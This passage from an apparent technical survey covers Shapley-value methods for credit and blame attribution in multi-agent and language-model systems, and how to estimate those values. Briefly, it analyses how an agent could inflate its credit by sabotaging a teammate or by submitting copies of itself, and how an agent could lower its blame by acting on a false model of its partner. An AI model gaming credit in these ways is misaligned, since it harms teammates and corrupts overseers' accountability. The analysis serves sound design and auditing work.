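| Shared reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
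| Leave-one-out | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Shapley value | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.8 |

Leave-one-out gives A the most to gain. The guarantee for difference rewards doesn't apply, because A's action now changes how well the team would do without A. Of the three, only the shared reward never gives A an incentive to harm the team.

These figures assume that B stays disabled in the coalition without A. If A does the damage during the run, replaying the run without A removes the damage, and B can succeed alone again. A's share then stays at 0.5 in the first case and falls to 0.4 in the second, so sabotage doesn't raise it. Sabotage can still raise A's share if the damage happened before the run, or if the replay doesn't restore something that A changed, such as a file.

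An agent can also gain credit by taking part twice, as a data owner can by submitting the same text twice. If either A or B is enough for the task, adding a copy of A raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3. But in the AND game, where the task needs both A and B, adding a copy of A lowers A's total from 1/2 to 1/3. B's share rises to 2/3 because B is still indispensable, while either copy of A can replace the other.

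Developers can remove both effects by treating all copies of an agent as one player. This is easy when they create the team themselves, but harder when agents can start other agents or when different companies supply the agents.

### Letting the agents bargain

So far, the developers have chosen how to divide the credit. *Shapley-Coop* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead lets agents with separate interests negotiate the division. In its simplest task, Escape Room, one agent must lose 1 by pulling a lever so that the other can leave and collect 10. Neither has a reason to pull the lever without compensation. Together they gain 9, and the Shapley value gives each 4.5, so the agent who leaves should give the other 5.5.

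During a task, each agent tells the others what it plans to do. It estimates what the group could achieve and considers whether its action would help or harm the others. It then asks for payment if the action would help them or offers compensation if it would harm them, and the others can accept, refuse or make a counter-offer. After the task, the agents estimate their contributions and negotiate the final shares.

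The formula for the final shares gives each agent its leave-one-out value, not its Shapley value. It uses the usual Shapley weight for each coalition, but multiplies it by the agent's marginal contribution to the full team instead of to that coalition. Since the weights add up to 1, the result is the agent's marginal contribution to the full team. In Escape Room, if neither agent can achieve anything alone, each gets 9, so their shares add up to twice the team's reward. The agents also don't appear to follow the formula closely. In one example, an agent listed damage, healing and "leadership" in its "Shapley" analysis, then proposed shares of 27%, 28%, 22% and 23%.

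Negotiation still seems to help the agents cooperate. In Escape Room, agents that couldn't negotiate always failed, and agents that negotiated without the Shapley prompts succeeded only sometimes. Agents given the Shapley prompts for use during the task cooperated but often divided the gains unfairly. The full procedure led to nearly equal shares.

Hua and colleagues also tested a game in which four heroes have ten turns to defeat a monster. A hero earns 2 points for attacking but only 0.5 for healing a teammate or drawing the monster's attacks, although the team needs all three. The game had three difficulty levels, with three results for each. Heroes who only negotiated never did enough damage to win, while those using the full procedure did in eight of the nine cases.

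The shares were also closer to those Hua and colleagues considered correct. They were off by an average of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 2.4 when the agents used only the in-task prompts. But the correct shares were all between 22% and 30%, so giving every agent 25% would have been off by an average of only 2.0 points.

In the third task, agents played the staff of a software company. Hua and colleagues compared each agent's share of the credit with a range based on its output of code, decisions, documents and bug fixes. When the team built a simple calculator, the programmer wrote 45 of the 52 lines of code but got 25%, below its range of 31–47%. The chief technology officer made two decisions and also got 25%, above its range of 5–12%. For a painting program, four of the six shares were within their ranges. The calculator results are poor evidence for Hua and colleagues' conclusion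 that their procedure allocates credit fairly.

### Dividing blame for a bad result

Blame requires a different game, because what matters is how much better the team could have done. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compare the team's actual performance with the best it could have achieved. Let $J$ be the team's expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. The value of a coalition $S$ is

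$$\Delta_S = \max_{\pi_S} J(\pi_S, \pi^b_{-S}) - J(\pi^b),$$

where $\pi^b$ is how the agents actually behave. This is how much the team would gain if the agents in $S$ switched to their best possible behaviour and everyone else carried on as before. An absent agent is therefore one that doesn't improve. For the full team, the value is the whole loss to be explained.

The Shapley value divides this loss exactly, but it can give an agent more blame for doing better. Triantafyllou and colleagues want a method to satisfy performance monotonicity: an agent's blame shouldn't rise when it changes its behaviour in a way that doesn't hurt the team, while everyone else's behaviour stays the same. They prove that no method satisfies this condition along with efficiency, symmetry and the null player axiom.

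A small example, which isn't from their paper, shows the conflict. A coder can write either a full program or a small patch. The full program is worth 1 if a tester checks it and 0 otherwise, and the patch is worth 0.1 either way. The tester never checks anything.

| Method | Coder's blame: program | Coder's blame: patch | Total blame: program | Total blame: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.05 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 |
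| Gain from improving that agent alone | 0.10 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Average participation | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

If the tester does nothing, the patch is the better choice because it raises the result from 0 to 0.1. But it also raises the coder's Shapley blame from 0.05 to 0.45. This is because the tester could fix almost everything alone if the coder wrote the program, whereas both agents have to change if the coder writes the patch, so they split the remaining loss equally.

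The method in the second row measures how much the team would gain if only that agent improved. It satisfies performance monotonicity, but it assigns no blame for a loss of 0.9 when two agents have to change together. It can also assign too much blame in total, as it does for the program.

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose average participation as a compromise. It divides each non-empty coalition's value equally among the members who could make a difference in some coalition, then averages the results. The total blame never exceeds the actual loss. In the example, the coder's blame falls from 0.20 to 0.15 when it writes the patch. But the method satisfies only a weaker form of performance monotonicity, which applies when a change in behaviour doesn't alter which agents could make a difference. It also leaves much of the loss unassigned.

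A simulation tested the incentive problem with one agent that steers and another that can overrule it but is penalized for doing so. The second agent plans ahead using a model of the first, which may be wrong. Average participation and a method that measures the gain from improving one agent alone both blamed the second agent least when its model was correct. The Shapley value could blame it less when its model was wrong, so an agent trying to minimize its Shapley blame would have a reason to act on a false model of its partner.

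In another simulation, four agents all made the wrong choice, and a certain number of them had to change for the team to succeed. The total blame, as a multiple of the actual loss, follows from the definitions:

| Agents who must change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Improving one alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.33 |
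| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.07 |

If all four have to change, average participation explains only 7% of the loss. This makes it nearly useless to an investigator who needs to account for a failure, and the Shapley value is clearly better for that purpose.

All of this assumes that the investigator knows how each agent behaves in every situation. When records are limited, Triantafyllou and colleagues recommend never blaming an agent more than full information would justify. They call this Blackstone consistency, after the jurist who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent to suffer. For each agent, the investigator assumes whichever behaviour fits the records and gives that agent the least blame. In the simulations, relying on a single best estimate often assigned an agent too much blame. The cautious method never did, but it accounted for less of the loss as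 uncertainty grew.

Some people in online discussions of AI alignment doubt that credit has one correct definition. They see no reason to average over coalitions with the Shapley value's particular weights, and they argue that an agent choosing what to do needs to know which action leads to the best outcome, which doesn't require dividing credit. Defenders reply that averaging keeps credit from depending on who happened to join first. The impossibility result gives the doubters some support, since it shows that any method that accounts for the whole loss and always rewards improvement must give up symmetry or the null player axiom.

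### Effects that pass through other agents

Average performance may not show which agent is to blame for a particular accident, so *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies specific events in a single run. An action often does most of its harm through other agents' responses to it. *Agent-Specific Effects* (2023) defines a measure of how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen group of agents.

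*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) uses the Shapley value to divide this effect among the agents. The players are the agents who act after the action in question. A coalition's value is how much the outcome changes if its members respond as they would have to a different action, while everyone else does what they did in the real run.

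One example is a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can overrule it. The treatment failed. If the clinician had overruled the AI at step 10, it would have succeeded with a probability of about 82%. This effect divides as follows:

| Path of the effect | Share |
|---|---|
| Changes in the patient's condition | 54.4% |
| The AI's later recommendations | 26.5% |
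| The clinician's own later decisions | 19.1% |

The split could make blame more precise. The clinician is responsible for their own later decisions and perhaps should have foreseen how the patient would respond, but may have had no way to predict the AI's recommendations. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest the clinician would then get 73.5% of the blame for the action. That judgment depends on what the clinician could have known, which the Shapley value doesn't measure.

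Averaging over coalitions is useful here because the separate effects of the AI and the clinician don't add up to their combined effect. Across 8,728 alternative actions in failed simulations, the sum of the separate effects differed from the combined effect by as much as 95%. The Shapley values always added up to the combined effect.

But the shares can mislead about responsibility. In another simulation, a language model told two other agents what to collect and where to deliver it. When the researchers made one of these agents pick up a different object, the language model changed its instructions. The model still got a Shapley value of 0 because it couldn't affect the world directly, and the agent that carried the object got all the credit. This is a reasonable account of who carried out the change, but an investigator may care more about who gave the order.

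These methods also depend on what would have happened in a run that never took place, which records alone can't establish. To adapt an example from Zhang, suppose an agent calls a tool exactly when some hidden condition holds, which is half the time, and the team always succeeds. The call may be essential when the condition holds and harmless otherwise, in which case always calling the tool would succeed 50 percentage points more often than never calling it. Or the call may be unnecessary when the condition holds and disastrous otherwise, in which case always calling it would succeed 50 points less often. Both explanations fit the records. The only ways to choose between them are to make further assumptions, as Triantafyllou and colleagues do, or to restore the hidden condition and run the team again with the other choice.

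## How much of a score is sampling error?

Most of the scores in the preceding sections are estimates, because computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all $2^n$ coalitions of $n$ players. At a millisecond per coalition, this takes 12 days for 30 players and over 36 million years for 60. Researchers therefore sample coalitions, so two runs of the same method on the same model can give different scores.

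### When exact scores are affordable

In an additive game, each player adds the same amount whoever is already present, so a single ordering gives the exact scores. A few other games have shortcuts, such as the formula that ShapE-GRPO uses when only the best suggestion counts. For a prediction model, the difficulty of computing exact scores depends on the kind of model and on how missing features are filled in.

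Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues (2020), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations*, proved that with independent features, calculating SHAP scores is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average output. Suppose every feature is 0 or 1, and the input to explain is all ones. To score one feature, fix its value and let $V_k$ be the sum of the coalition values over all coalitions of $k$ other features. If $p_j$ is the probability that feature $j$ equals 1, replace it with $(p_j+z)/(1+z)$ for some number $z > 0$. The model's average output under these new probabilities, $E_z[f]$, satisfies

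$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} z^k\, V_k = (1+z)^{n-1}\, E_z[f].$$

Calculating the average for $n$ different values of $z$ gives $n$ equations, which determine every $V_k$. Doing this with the feature fixed at 1 and again with it fixed at 0 gives the feature's Shapley value.

The average output is easy to calculate for linear regression and decision trees. For logistic regression and networks with sigmoid units, calculating it is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of counting problems with no known fast solution. But logistic regression is hard only when the output being explained is the probability. Its log-odds are a weighted sum of the features, so explaining those instead gives an additive game.

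Correlated features make conditional scores hard to compute even for simple models. Van den Broeck and colleagues showed that this holds when the data distribution is a table of records, so no change to TreeSHAP, a popular fast algorithm for trees, can make it compute exact conditional scores quickly in every case. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) found that interventional scores and scores with a fixed baseline stay easy to compute for linear models, single trees and sums of trees. They become hard to compute if the trees decide by majority vote. Additivity explains the difference because it applies to sums of games, and a majority vote isn't a sum of the trees' games.

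Exact scores are generally hard to compute for neural networks, even with a fixed baseline. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (2025) found that, for networks with binary values, they can be computed efficiently if the network's width and sparsity are fixed, but limiting the depth alone doesn't help.

### Sampling orderings

The simplest estimate follows the definition of the Shapley value:

1. Draw a random ordering of the players.
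2. Calculate $v(\emptyset)$, then add the players one at a time. Calculate the coalition value after each addition and record the change as that player's marginal contribution.
3. Repeat this for $m$ orderings and average each player's contributions.

Each ordering takes $n+1$ coalition values. *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) points out that this is about half as many as calculating each marginal contribution separately would take, because each coalition value ends one step and starts the next. The estimate is right on average, and its typical error with $m$ orderings is proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving the error takes four times as many orderings.

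Truncation, which Ghorbani and Zou used when scoring filters, reduces the compute needed for each ordering. If a model trained on the first 200 of 1,000 examples is already within 0.001 of the final accuracy, a researcher can stop there and record 0 for the other 800, which avoids 80% of the training runs. This introduces a small systematic error that sampling more orderings doesn't remove, because players who enter late get 0 even if they would have added a little.

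Antithetic sampling makes better use of the orderings by following each one with its reverse. Suppose a game has interactions between pairs of players but none between larger groups. In any ordering, player $i$ contributes its individual dividend plus its joint dividend with each player who came before. In the reverse ordering, it gets the joint dividends with all the others. The average is

$$d(\{i\}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{j \neq i} d(\{i,j\}) = \phi_i,$$

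so one ordering and its reverse give every score exactly. Interactions among three or more players spoil this, but reversal still helps. Mitchell and colleagues compared five existing methods on models trained on six datasets, and reversed orderings had the lowest error every time.

### How many orderings are enough?

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent random numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation* (2013) applied it to a single player. If marginal contributions lie between −1 and 1, then

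$$\Pr\big[\,|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \geq \epsilon\,\big] \leq 2e^{-m\epsilon^2/2}.$$

The probability that at least one of $n$ scores is off by $\epsilon$ or more is at most $n$ times this. Requiring that to be no larger than $\delta$ gives

$$m \geq \frac{2}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}.$$

With 1,000 players, an error of at most 0.01 and 95% confidence, this comes to about 212,000 orderings, or 212 million coalition values. At one second per value, the calculation takes almost seven years.

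Even that isn't very accurate. If the total to be shared is 1, the average share is 0.001, only a tenth of the permitted error. Reducing the permitted error to a tenth of the average share multiplies the number of coalition values required by 10,000, to about 2.1 trillion. *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation* (2026) analyzes the same problem for one class of games with $I$ players. The absolute error has to shrink faster than $(\log I)/I$ for the relative error of a player's score to vanish as $I$ grows.

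The bound covers the worst case, a player who adds 1 in half of the orderings and subtracts 1 in the other half. Most players' contributions vary much less. The typical error after $m$ orderings is $\sigma_i/\sqrt{m}$, where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of the player's marginal contributions. In an additive game, $\sigma_i$ is 0.

Some fairly ordinary games still need many sampled orderings. Suppose 1,000 identical voters need 501 votes to pass a proposal. In each ordering, the 501st voter contributes 1 and everyone else contributes 0, so each voter's correct score is 0.001. After 1,000 orderings, which require computing about a million coalition values, roughly 370 voters would have a score of 0, and the highest-scoring voter would probably have five or six times the correct score. Because the voters are identical, this ranking would be entirely noise. Reducing the typical error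 to a tenth of the correct score takes about 100,000 orderings.

*Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles* (2026) compared sampled scores with exact ones for real groups of classifiers that vote. The sampled rankings were mostly good, but in some cases their rank correlation with the exact Shapley values was below 0.3. Some relative errors were also large, probably because the scores were so small.

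### Getting more from each coalition value

When researchers sample orderings, each coalition value affects the scores of at most two players, the one who has just joined and the one who joins next. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced along with SHAP, uses every value for every score. It relies on the weighted regression from the section on interactions, whose exact solution is the Shapley value. Instead of using all $2^n$ coalitions, it draws a sample, with probabilities proportional to the regression weights, and solves

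$$\min_{\phi} \sum_{\text{sampled } S}\Big(v(\emptyset) + \sum_{i \in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(N) - v(\emptyset).$$

It is hard to prove that KernelSHAP's estimate is right on average. Covert and Lee (*Improving KernelSHAP*, 2020) built a version that is provably right on average, but it needed at least 20 times as many samples to reach the same accuracy. In their tests, nearly all of KernelSHAP's error was random variation, so they recommend keeping the original.

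They also proposed pairing each sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other players. This made KernelSHAP about nine times faster on average. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) explains why. Any game is the sum of two parts:

$$v(S) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) - v(N \setminus S)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(S) + v(N \setminus S)\big].$$

The second part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, and its Shapley values are all 0. Pairing removes it from the regression, so it can't add noise.

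Pairing doesn't always help estimators that average weighted coalition values without fitting a regression to the sample. Li, Yu and Low (2026) prove in *Adalina* that pairing improves these estimators if $v$ never changes sign, but can make them worse if $v$ takes both positive and negative values.

Leverage SHAP, from Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, changes which coalitions the regression uses. KernelSHAP mostly draws very small and very large ones, while Leverage SHAP draws every size equally often and corrects for this with weights. With a number of coalition values roughly proportional to $n \log n$, it finds a regression fit almost as good as the best possible. This implies

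$$\|\hat\phi - \phi\|^2 \leq \epsilon\,\gamma\,\|\phi\|^2,$$

where $\epsilon$ shrinks as the sample grows and $\gamma$ measures how badly an additive game fits $v$. The guarantee is therefore weakest when interactions are strong, and Musco and Witter found that all the regression methods they tested did become less accurate as $\gamma$ rose.

In *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, Witter, Liu and Musco (2025) use additivity to handle interactions. They fit decision trees $f$ to the sampled coalition values and calculate the trees' Shapley values exactly. Since $\phi(v) = \phi(f) + \phi(v-f)$, they only have to estimate the scores of the remainder $v - f$, which is small if the trees fit well. They estimate these scores from coalitions they didn't use to fit the trees, because trees fit their training data too closely. ProxySPEX also fits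 trees but doesn't correct for the remainder, so its error may persist no matter how many coalitions it samples.

The table shows the typical error of a whole list of scores as a percentage of the list's size. The percentages are square roots of the average squared errors in the two papers. Each paper used eight datasets, but the two sets were not identical.

| Method | 10 coalition values per feature | 40 coalition values per feature |
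|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, basic version | 23% | – |
| Sampled orderings (SHAP software) | – | 3.8% |
| KernelSHAP (SHAP software) | 9% | 3.0% |
| Leverage SHAP | 7% | 2.1% |
| Regression adjustment with trees | – | **1.2%** |

These errors are far smaller than the bounds Hoeffding's inequality guarantees at such budgets. The papers report squared errors, which makes the differences between methods look larger. Witter and colleagues' "11×" improvement over sampled orderings is about 3.3× in unsquared error. With very few coalition values, their tree method does worse than KernelSHAP because there is too little data to train the trees.

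In the table, an error of 3% for the whole list mostly reflects the large scores, so a small score can still have the wrong sign. Checking the estimates required exact scores, so most of the larger tests used tree-based models, which other trees can imitate easily. Estimates for a language model with complicated interactions could be much worse.

The Adalina algorithm uses a simpler correction than trees. Adding a constant to every coalition value changes no Shapley value but makes many estimates noisier, so the algorithm keeps a running average of $v$ and subtracts it. Li and colleagues also tighten the worst-case bound on how many coalition values are needed. Suppose there are 1,000 players, coalition values lie between 0 and 1, and the square root of the summed squared errors must stay within 0.01 with 95% confidence. Their formula then requires about 1.4 billion coalition values, compared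 with 212 billion for a theorem about sampled orderings in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019). In their experiments, Adalina did well on other semivalues, but the unbiased version of KernelSHAP was sometimes much better for the Shapley value.

### When the coalition values are wrong

All of this assumes that each coalition has a single value that the researcher can find. But in many alignment research uses, $v$ is itself noisy, because training starts from random parameters or a language model samples its words.

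Training noise can add more error than the choice of coalitions does. Suppose the accuracy of models trained on the same data varies with a standard deviation of 0.01. A marginal contribution is the difference between two models' accuracies, so its noise has a standard deviation of about 0.014. With 1,000 players and an average share of 0.001, reducing the typical error to 0.0001 takes 20,000 orderings, even in an additive game where one ordering would be enough without the noise.

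This noise averages out if every evaluation is a fresh draw. Covert and Lee show that you don't need to measure each coalition precisely. When a coalition's value is an average over a dataset, their method tests each sampled coalition on one randomly chosen example, which is far faster than using the whole dataset. The result is the Shapley value of the average game.

Noise doesn't average out if the calculation keeps reusing the same data. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes a method that draws a fixed pool of data for each player and then resamples from it. Using more orderings reduces the sampling error, but only a larger pool reduces the error from the pool's limited size. A small test set or a small set of background records has the same effect.

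A systematic error arises when researchers replace $v$ with something cheaper. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses a trained network to predict coalition values, and separates the resulting error into two parts:

$$|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \leq B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2n/\delta)}{M}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

Here $M$ is the number of orderings, $B$ is the largest possible marginal contribution, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the largest error in any predicted coalition value. With $B = 1$, the first term is the Hoeffding calculation above, solved for the error. The second term does not shrink as $M$ grows. It has a factor of 2 because a marginal contribution is the difference between two predictions, which may be wrong in opposite directions. If the predictions can be off by 0.05, the scores can be off by 0.1, which is twice the average share when 20 players split a total of 1.

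KNN-Shapley has no sampling error, so all of its error comes from replacing the language model with a simpler classifier. A researcher can check such a substitute by calculating the true values of a few dozen random coalitions and comparing them with those the substitute gives.

Even an accurate $v$ may be one of several reasonable choices. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) varied the coalition value in defensible ways and found that the typical training example could move far up or down the ranking. Shapley rankings were especially sensitive to the treatment of very small coalitions. More sampling makes each ranking more precise but does not resolve the conflict between them.

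### What a paper should report

The budget should include the number of coalition values, the number of repeated measurements of each, and the computing time. The number of coalitions alone is a poor guide to computing time, since one value may take a single run of a model or a whole training run. The choice of players also affects computing time, as the difference between SCAR's token and phrase versions shows.

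Each score also needs a confidence interval. Covert and Lee calculate 95% intervals while KernelSHAP runs, and suggest stopping when the largest standard error falls below, for example, 1% of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so an early estimate of it also predicts how many more samples are needed to reach that threshold. These intervals don't account for systematic error in $v$. They can also miss the correct score when contributions are rare and large. In the voting example, a voter who is never decisive in 1,000 sampled orderings has a recorded standard deviation of 0, so the usual interval is [0, 0], which excludes the correct score of 0.001.

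Rankings need a separate check, because neighbouring scores can be very close. If 1,000 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 0.002, neighbours are about 0.000002 apart. A list of the top ten is certain to be right only if every error is less than half the gap between the tenth and eleventh scores. In practice, researchers can test a ranking by repeating the whole calculation with new random draws and reporting how much the rankings agree, much as Song and colleagues did with the two halves of their estimate.

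Many researchers also check that the scores add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$. This can't show that the scores are accurate, because the contributions in any single ordering add up to that total, and KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint. In the A-B-C game, the single ordering A, B, C gives B a score of 1 and the other two 0, which is the correct total even though all three scores are wrong. The check is still useful for catching programming errors, heavy truncation, and methods that calculate something other than the Shapley value, such as leave-one-out.

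## Which rules give up an axiom, and what do they gain?

More samples bring an estimate closer to the Shapley value, but some tasks may need a different rule. Since only one rule satisfies all four axioms, every alternative gives up at least one. This is how some of them score the A-B-C game, in which A needs a partner and either B or C will do:

| Rule | Axiom given up | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
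| Shapley value | None | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Leave-one-out | Efficiency | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Banzhaf value | Efficiency | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Beta Shapley (4, 1) | Efficiency | 1/3 | 2/15 | 2/15 |
| Owen value, A and B grouped | Symmetry | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Asymmetric Shapley value, order A, B, C | Symmetry | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nucleolus | Additivity | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Few researchers want to drop the null player axiom. Reyero Lobo and colleagues would even strengthen it, so that a feature scores 0 whenever it adds nothing beyond the others.

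### Without efficiency: other weights on coalition sizes

A semivalue satisfies the other three axioms but need not satisfy efficiency. If $\bar\Delta_k(i)$ is player $i$'s average marginal contribution to coalitions of $k$ other players, every semivalue has the form

$$\psi_i = \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k\,\bar\Delta_k(i), \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} w_k = 1.$$

The Shapley value sets every $w_k$ to $1/n$, and leave-one-out puts all the weight on $k = n-1$. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, so $w_k = \binom{n-1}{k}/2^{n-1}$. Most coalitions are medium-sized, so with 1,000 training examples, nearly all the weight falls on coalitions of 450 to 550 examples.

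Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, prove that the Banzhaf value is the semivalue whose rankings best withstand errors in $v$. They consider two players, one of whom adds at least $\tau$ more than the other on average at every coalition size. The safety margin is the smallest error that could reverse their order, measured as the square root of the summed squared errors over all coalition values. With 20 players, the margin is 13 times as large for Shapley values as for leave-one-out, and 512 times as large for Banzhaf values. An adversary who wants to change a ranking would alter the values of the coalitions with the largest weights, but the Banzhaf value weights all coalitions equally.

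The total error also grows with the number of coalitions, so these margins are easier to interpret as a typical error per coalition. Banzhaf rankings withstand typical errors up to a fixed fraction of $\tau$, regardless of the number of players. With 20 players, the limit for Shapley values is only about 1% of $\tau$. Both limits are for the worst possible pattern of errors, which random training noise is unlikely to produce.

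Wang and Jia also scored 20 images five times, changing only the random seed for training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.001 for leave-one-out, 0.038 for Shapley values and 0.856 for Banzhaf values. The Banzhaf value's advantage was less clear when they put the scores to use. When they looked for mislabelled examples in 13 datasets, it did best on six, more than any other rule. But its average F1 score, which combines how many errors a method finds with how often the examples it flags are errors, was slightly lower than the Shapley value's (0.33 against 0.35). When they used the scores to weight examples during training, the Banzhaf value had the highest accuracy or tied for it on 11 datasets, but its average lead over the Shapley value was less than one percentage point.

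Banzhaf values are easy to estimate by comparing the average value of coalitions that include a player with the average of those that don't, as TokenSHAP does. Every coalition value then helps to score every player. This was a clear advantage over sampling orderings, but the regression methods in the previous section now offer it for Shapley values too.

The drawback is that the scores can add up to almost anything. If any one of 20 players can produce a result worth 1 alone, each gets a Banzhaf value of about 0.000002, and the total is about 0.00004.

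Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, change the weights for a different reason. One more example hardly affects a model that already has plenty of data, so marginal contributions to large coalitions are mostly noise. In their tests with 200 examples, the contributions of correct and mislabelled examples were hard to tell apart once the coalition had more than 150 members. Their weights are

$$w_k = \binom{n-1}{k}\frac{B(k+\beta,\; n-1-k+\alpha)}{B(\alpha,\beta)},$$

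where $B$ is the beta function, a standard integral. Setting $\alpha = \beta = 1$ gives the Shapley value, and a larger $\alpha$ moves weight to small coalitions. With 200 examples, the average coalition size under these weights is about 100 for the Shapley value and 12 for Beta(16, 1).

Across 15 datasets, Beta(16, 1) found mislabelled examples with an average F1 score of 0.458, compared with 0.411 for Data Shapley and 0.178 for leave-one-out. Data Shapley was slightly better at choosing which examples to remove from the full dataset, where large coalitions matter more. The gain also seems to depend on the model. Kwon and Zou used logistic regression, which has little training noise. In Wang and Jia's tests with neural networks, Beta(16, 1) was worse than Data Shapley at finding mislabelled examples on seven of the nine datasets where they ran both. Another weakness is that players who need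 partners score low when small coalitions get most of the weight, as in the A-B-C game.

Efficiency matters when the shares have to add up to the total, as when dividing a fixed payment among data owners or accounting for the whole of a loss. SCAR also needs it, because its guarantee relies on leaving the total reward unchanged. Efficiency isn't needed for ranking, because multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change the order. A semivalue is therefore enough for finding mislabelled data or choosing which network components to remove.

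Rescaling Banzhaf values can make them add up to the full result, and in the A-B-C game it gives 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. But the scaling factor differs between games, so the rescaled scores violate additivity. Kwon and Zou prove that two semivalues with the same total in every game are identical, so the Shapley value is the only semivalue that always adds up to the full result.

### Without symmetry: players in groups

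The Owen value averages over only those orderings in which the members of each group enter one after another. For a player $i$ in a group $G$ of $g$ members, with $m$ groups in all,

$$\omega_i = \sum_{T}\sum_{K}\frac{|T|!\,(m-|T|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|K|!\,(g-|K|-1)!}{g!}\,\big[v(Q_T\cup K\cup\{i\}) - v(Q_T\cup K)\big].$$

Here $T$ is a set of other groups, $Q_T$ contains all their members, and $K$ is a subset of $G$ without $i$.

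Suppose a fourth player, D, joins the A-B-C game, and A now needs any one of B, C and D. The shares depend on the groups:

| Groups | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley value) | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| {A, B} and {C, D} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| {A} and {B, C, D} | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| {A, B, C} and {D} | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0 |

B, C and D are interchangeable, but in the second row B gets 1/4 while C and D get nothing. C and D always enter together, either before A and B, when they achieve nothing, or after them, when the result is already complete. Symmetry still holds within each group.

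The third row shows the main benefit. If B, C and D are copies of one feature or one agent, grouping them leaves A with 1/2 however many copies there are. *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values* (2026) uses the fact that the Owen values in a group add up to the Shapley value of the group as a single player. A researcher can therefore report a score for each sentence and divide it among the words, and the word scores will add up to the sentence score.

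Grouping also reduces computation. Fifty players have about $10^{15}$ coalitions, but if they form ten groups of five, exact Owen values require at most 163,840 coalition values. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)* (2026) adds further levels, so that an image can be divided into objects, their parts and pixels. However, someone has to choose the groups. In the example, changing the grouping from the last row's to the second row's triples B's share, although the players can do the same things in both.

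### Without symmetry: causes or time

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, instead give each ordering $\pi$ its own probability $p(\pi)$:

$$\phi_i^{(p)} = \sum_\pi p(\pi)\,\big[v(P_i^\pi\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\big].$$

They usually allow only orderings in which known causes enter before their effects. If one feature determines another, the cause gets all the credit for the information the two share, whereas the Shapley value would split that credit between them.

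One test of asymmetric Shapley values used a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than \$50,000. Age, sex, native country and race entered before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small score with ordinary Shapley values but the largest with asymmetric ones, because it entered before marital status, occupation and working hours, which it helps to predict. This result would be useful to an auditor looking for discrimination.

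The drawback is that the result depends on causal assumptions. In the moving company's model, which recommends every man and no woman, conditional Shapley values give sex and lifting ability 0.05 each. If sex enters first, it gets 0.10 and lifting ability gets 0. Frye and colleagues also describe the reverse order, in which effects enter before causes. Lifting ability then gets all the credit, and a rule based entirely on sex looks as if it were based on ability.

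Frye and colleagues reply that users can include as much or as little causal knowledge as they have, and that the method gives the ordinary Shapley value if they include none. This answer is reasonable when the causal order is obvious, as with age and education, but less convincing for features such as health and income, which affect each other. *shapr* (2025), a software package that offers both asymmetric and causal Shapley values, leaves the user to specify the causal order.

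Time seems to provide an order that needs no such judgment. If only the actual order counts, the credit for step $t$ is

$$v(\{1,\dots,t\}) - v(\{1,\dots,t-1\}),$$

and the calculation takes $n+1$ coalition values instead of $2^n$. This suits text that a model writes and actions that agents take, provided that $v$ is the expected final result given the history so far, as in VinePPO. If $v$ measures only what a team has already achieved, an agent who makes a good plan gets nothing and the one who finishes the task gets everything, like B in the table for the order A, B, C.

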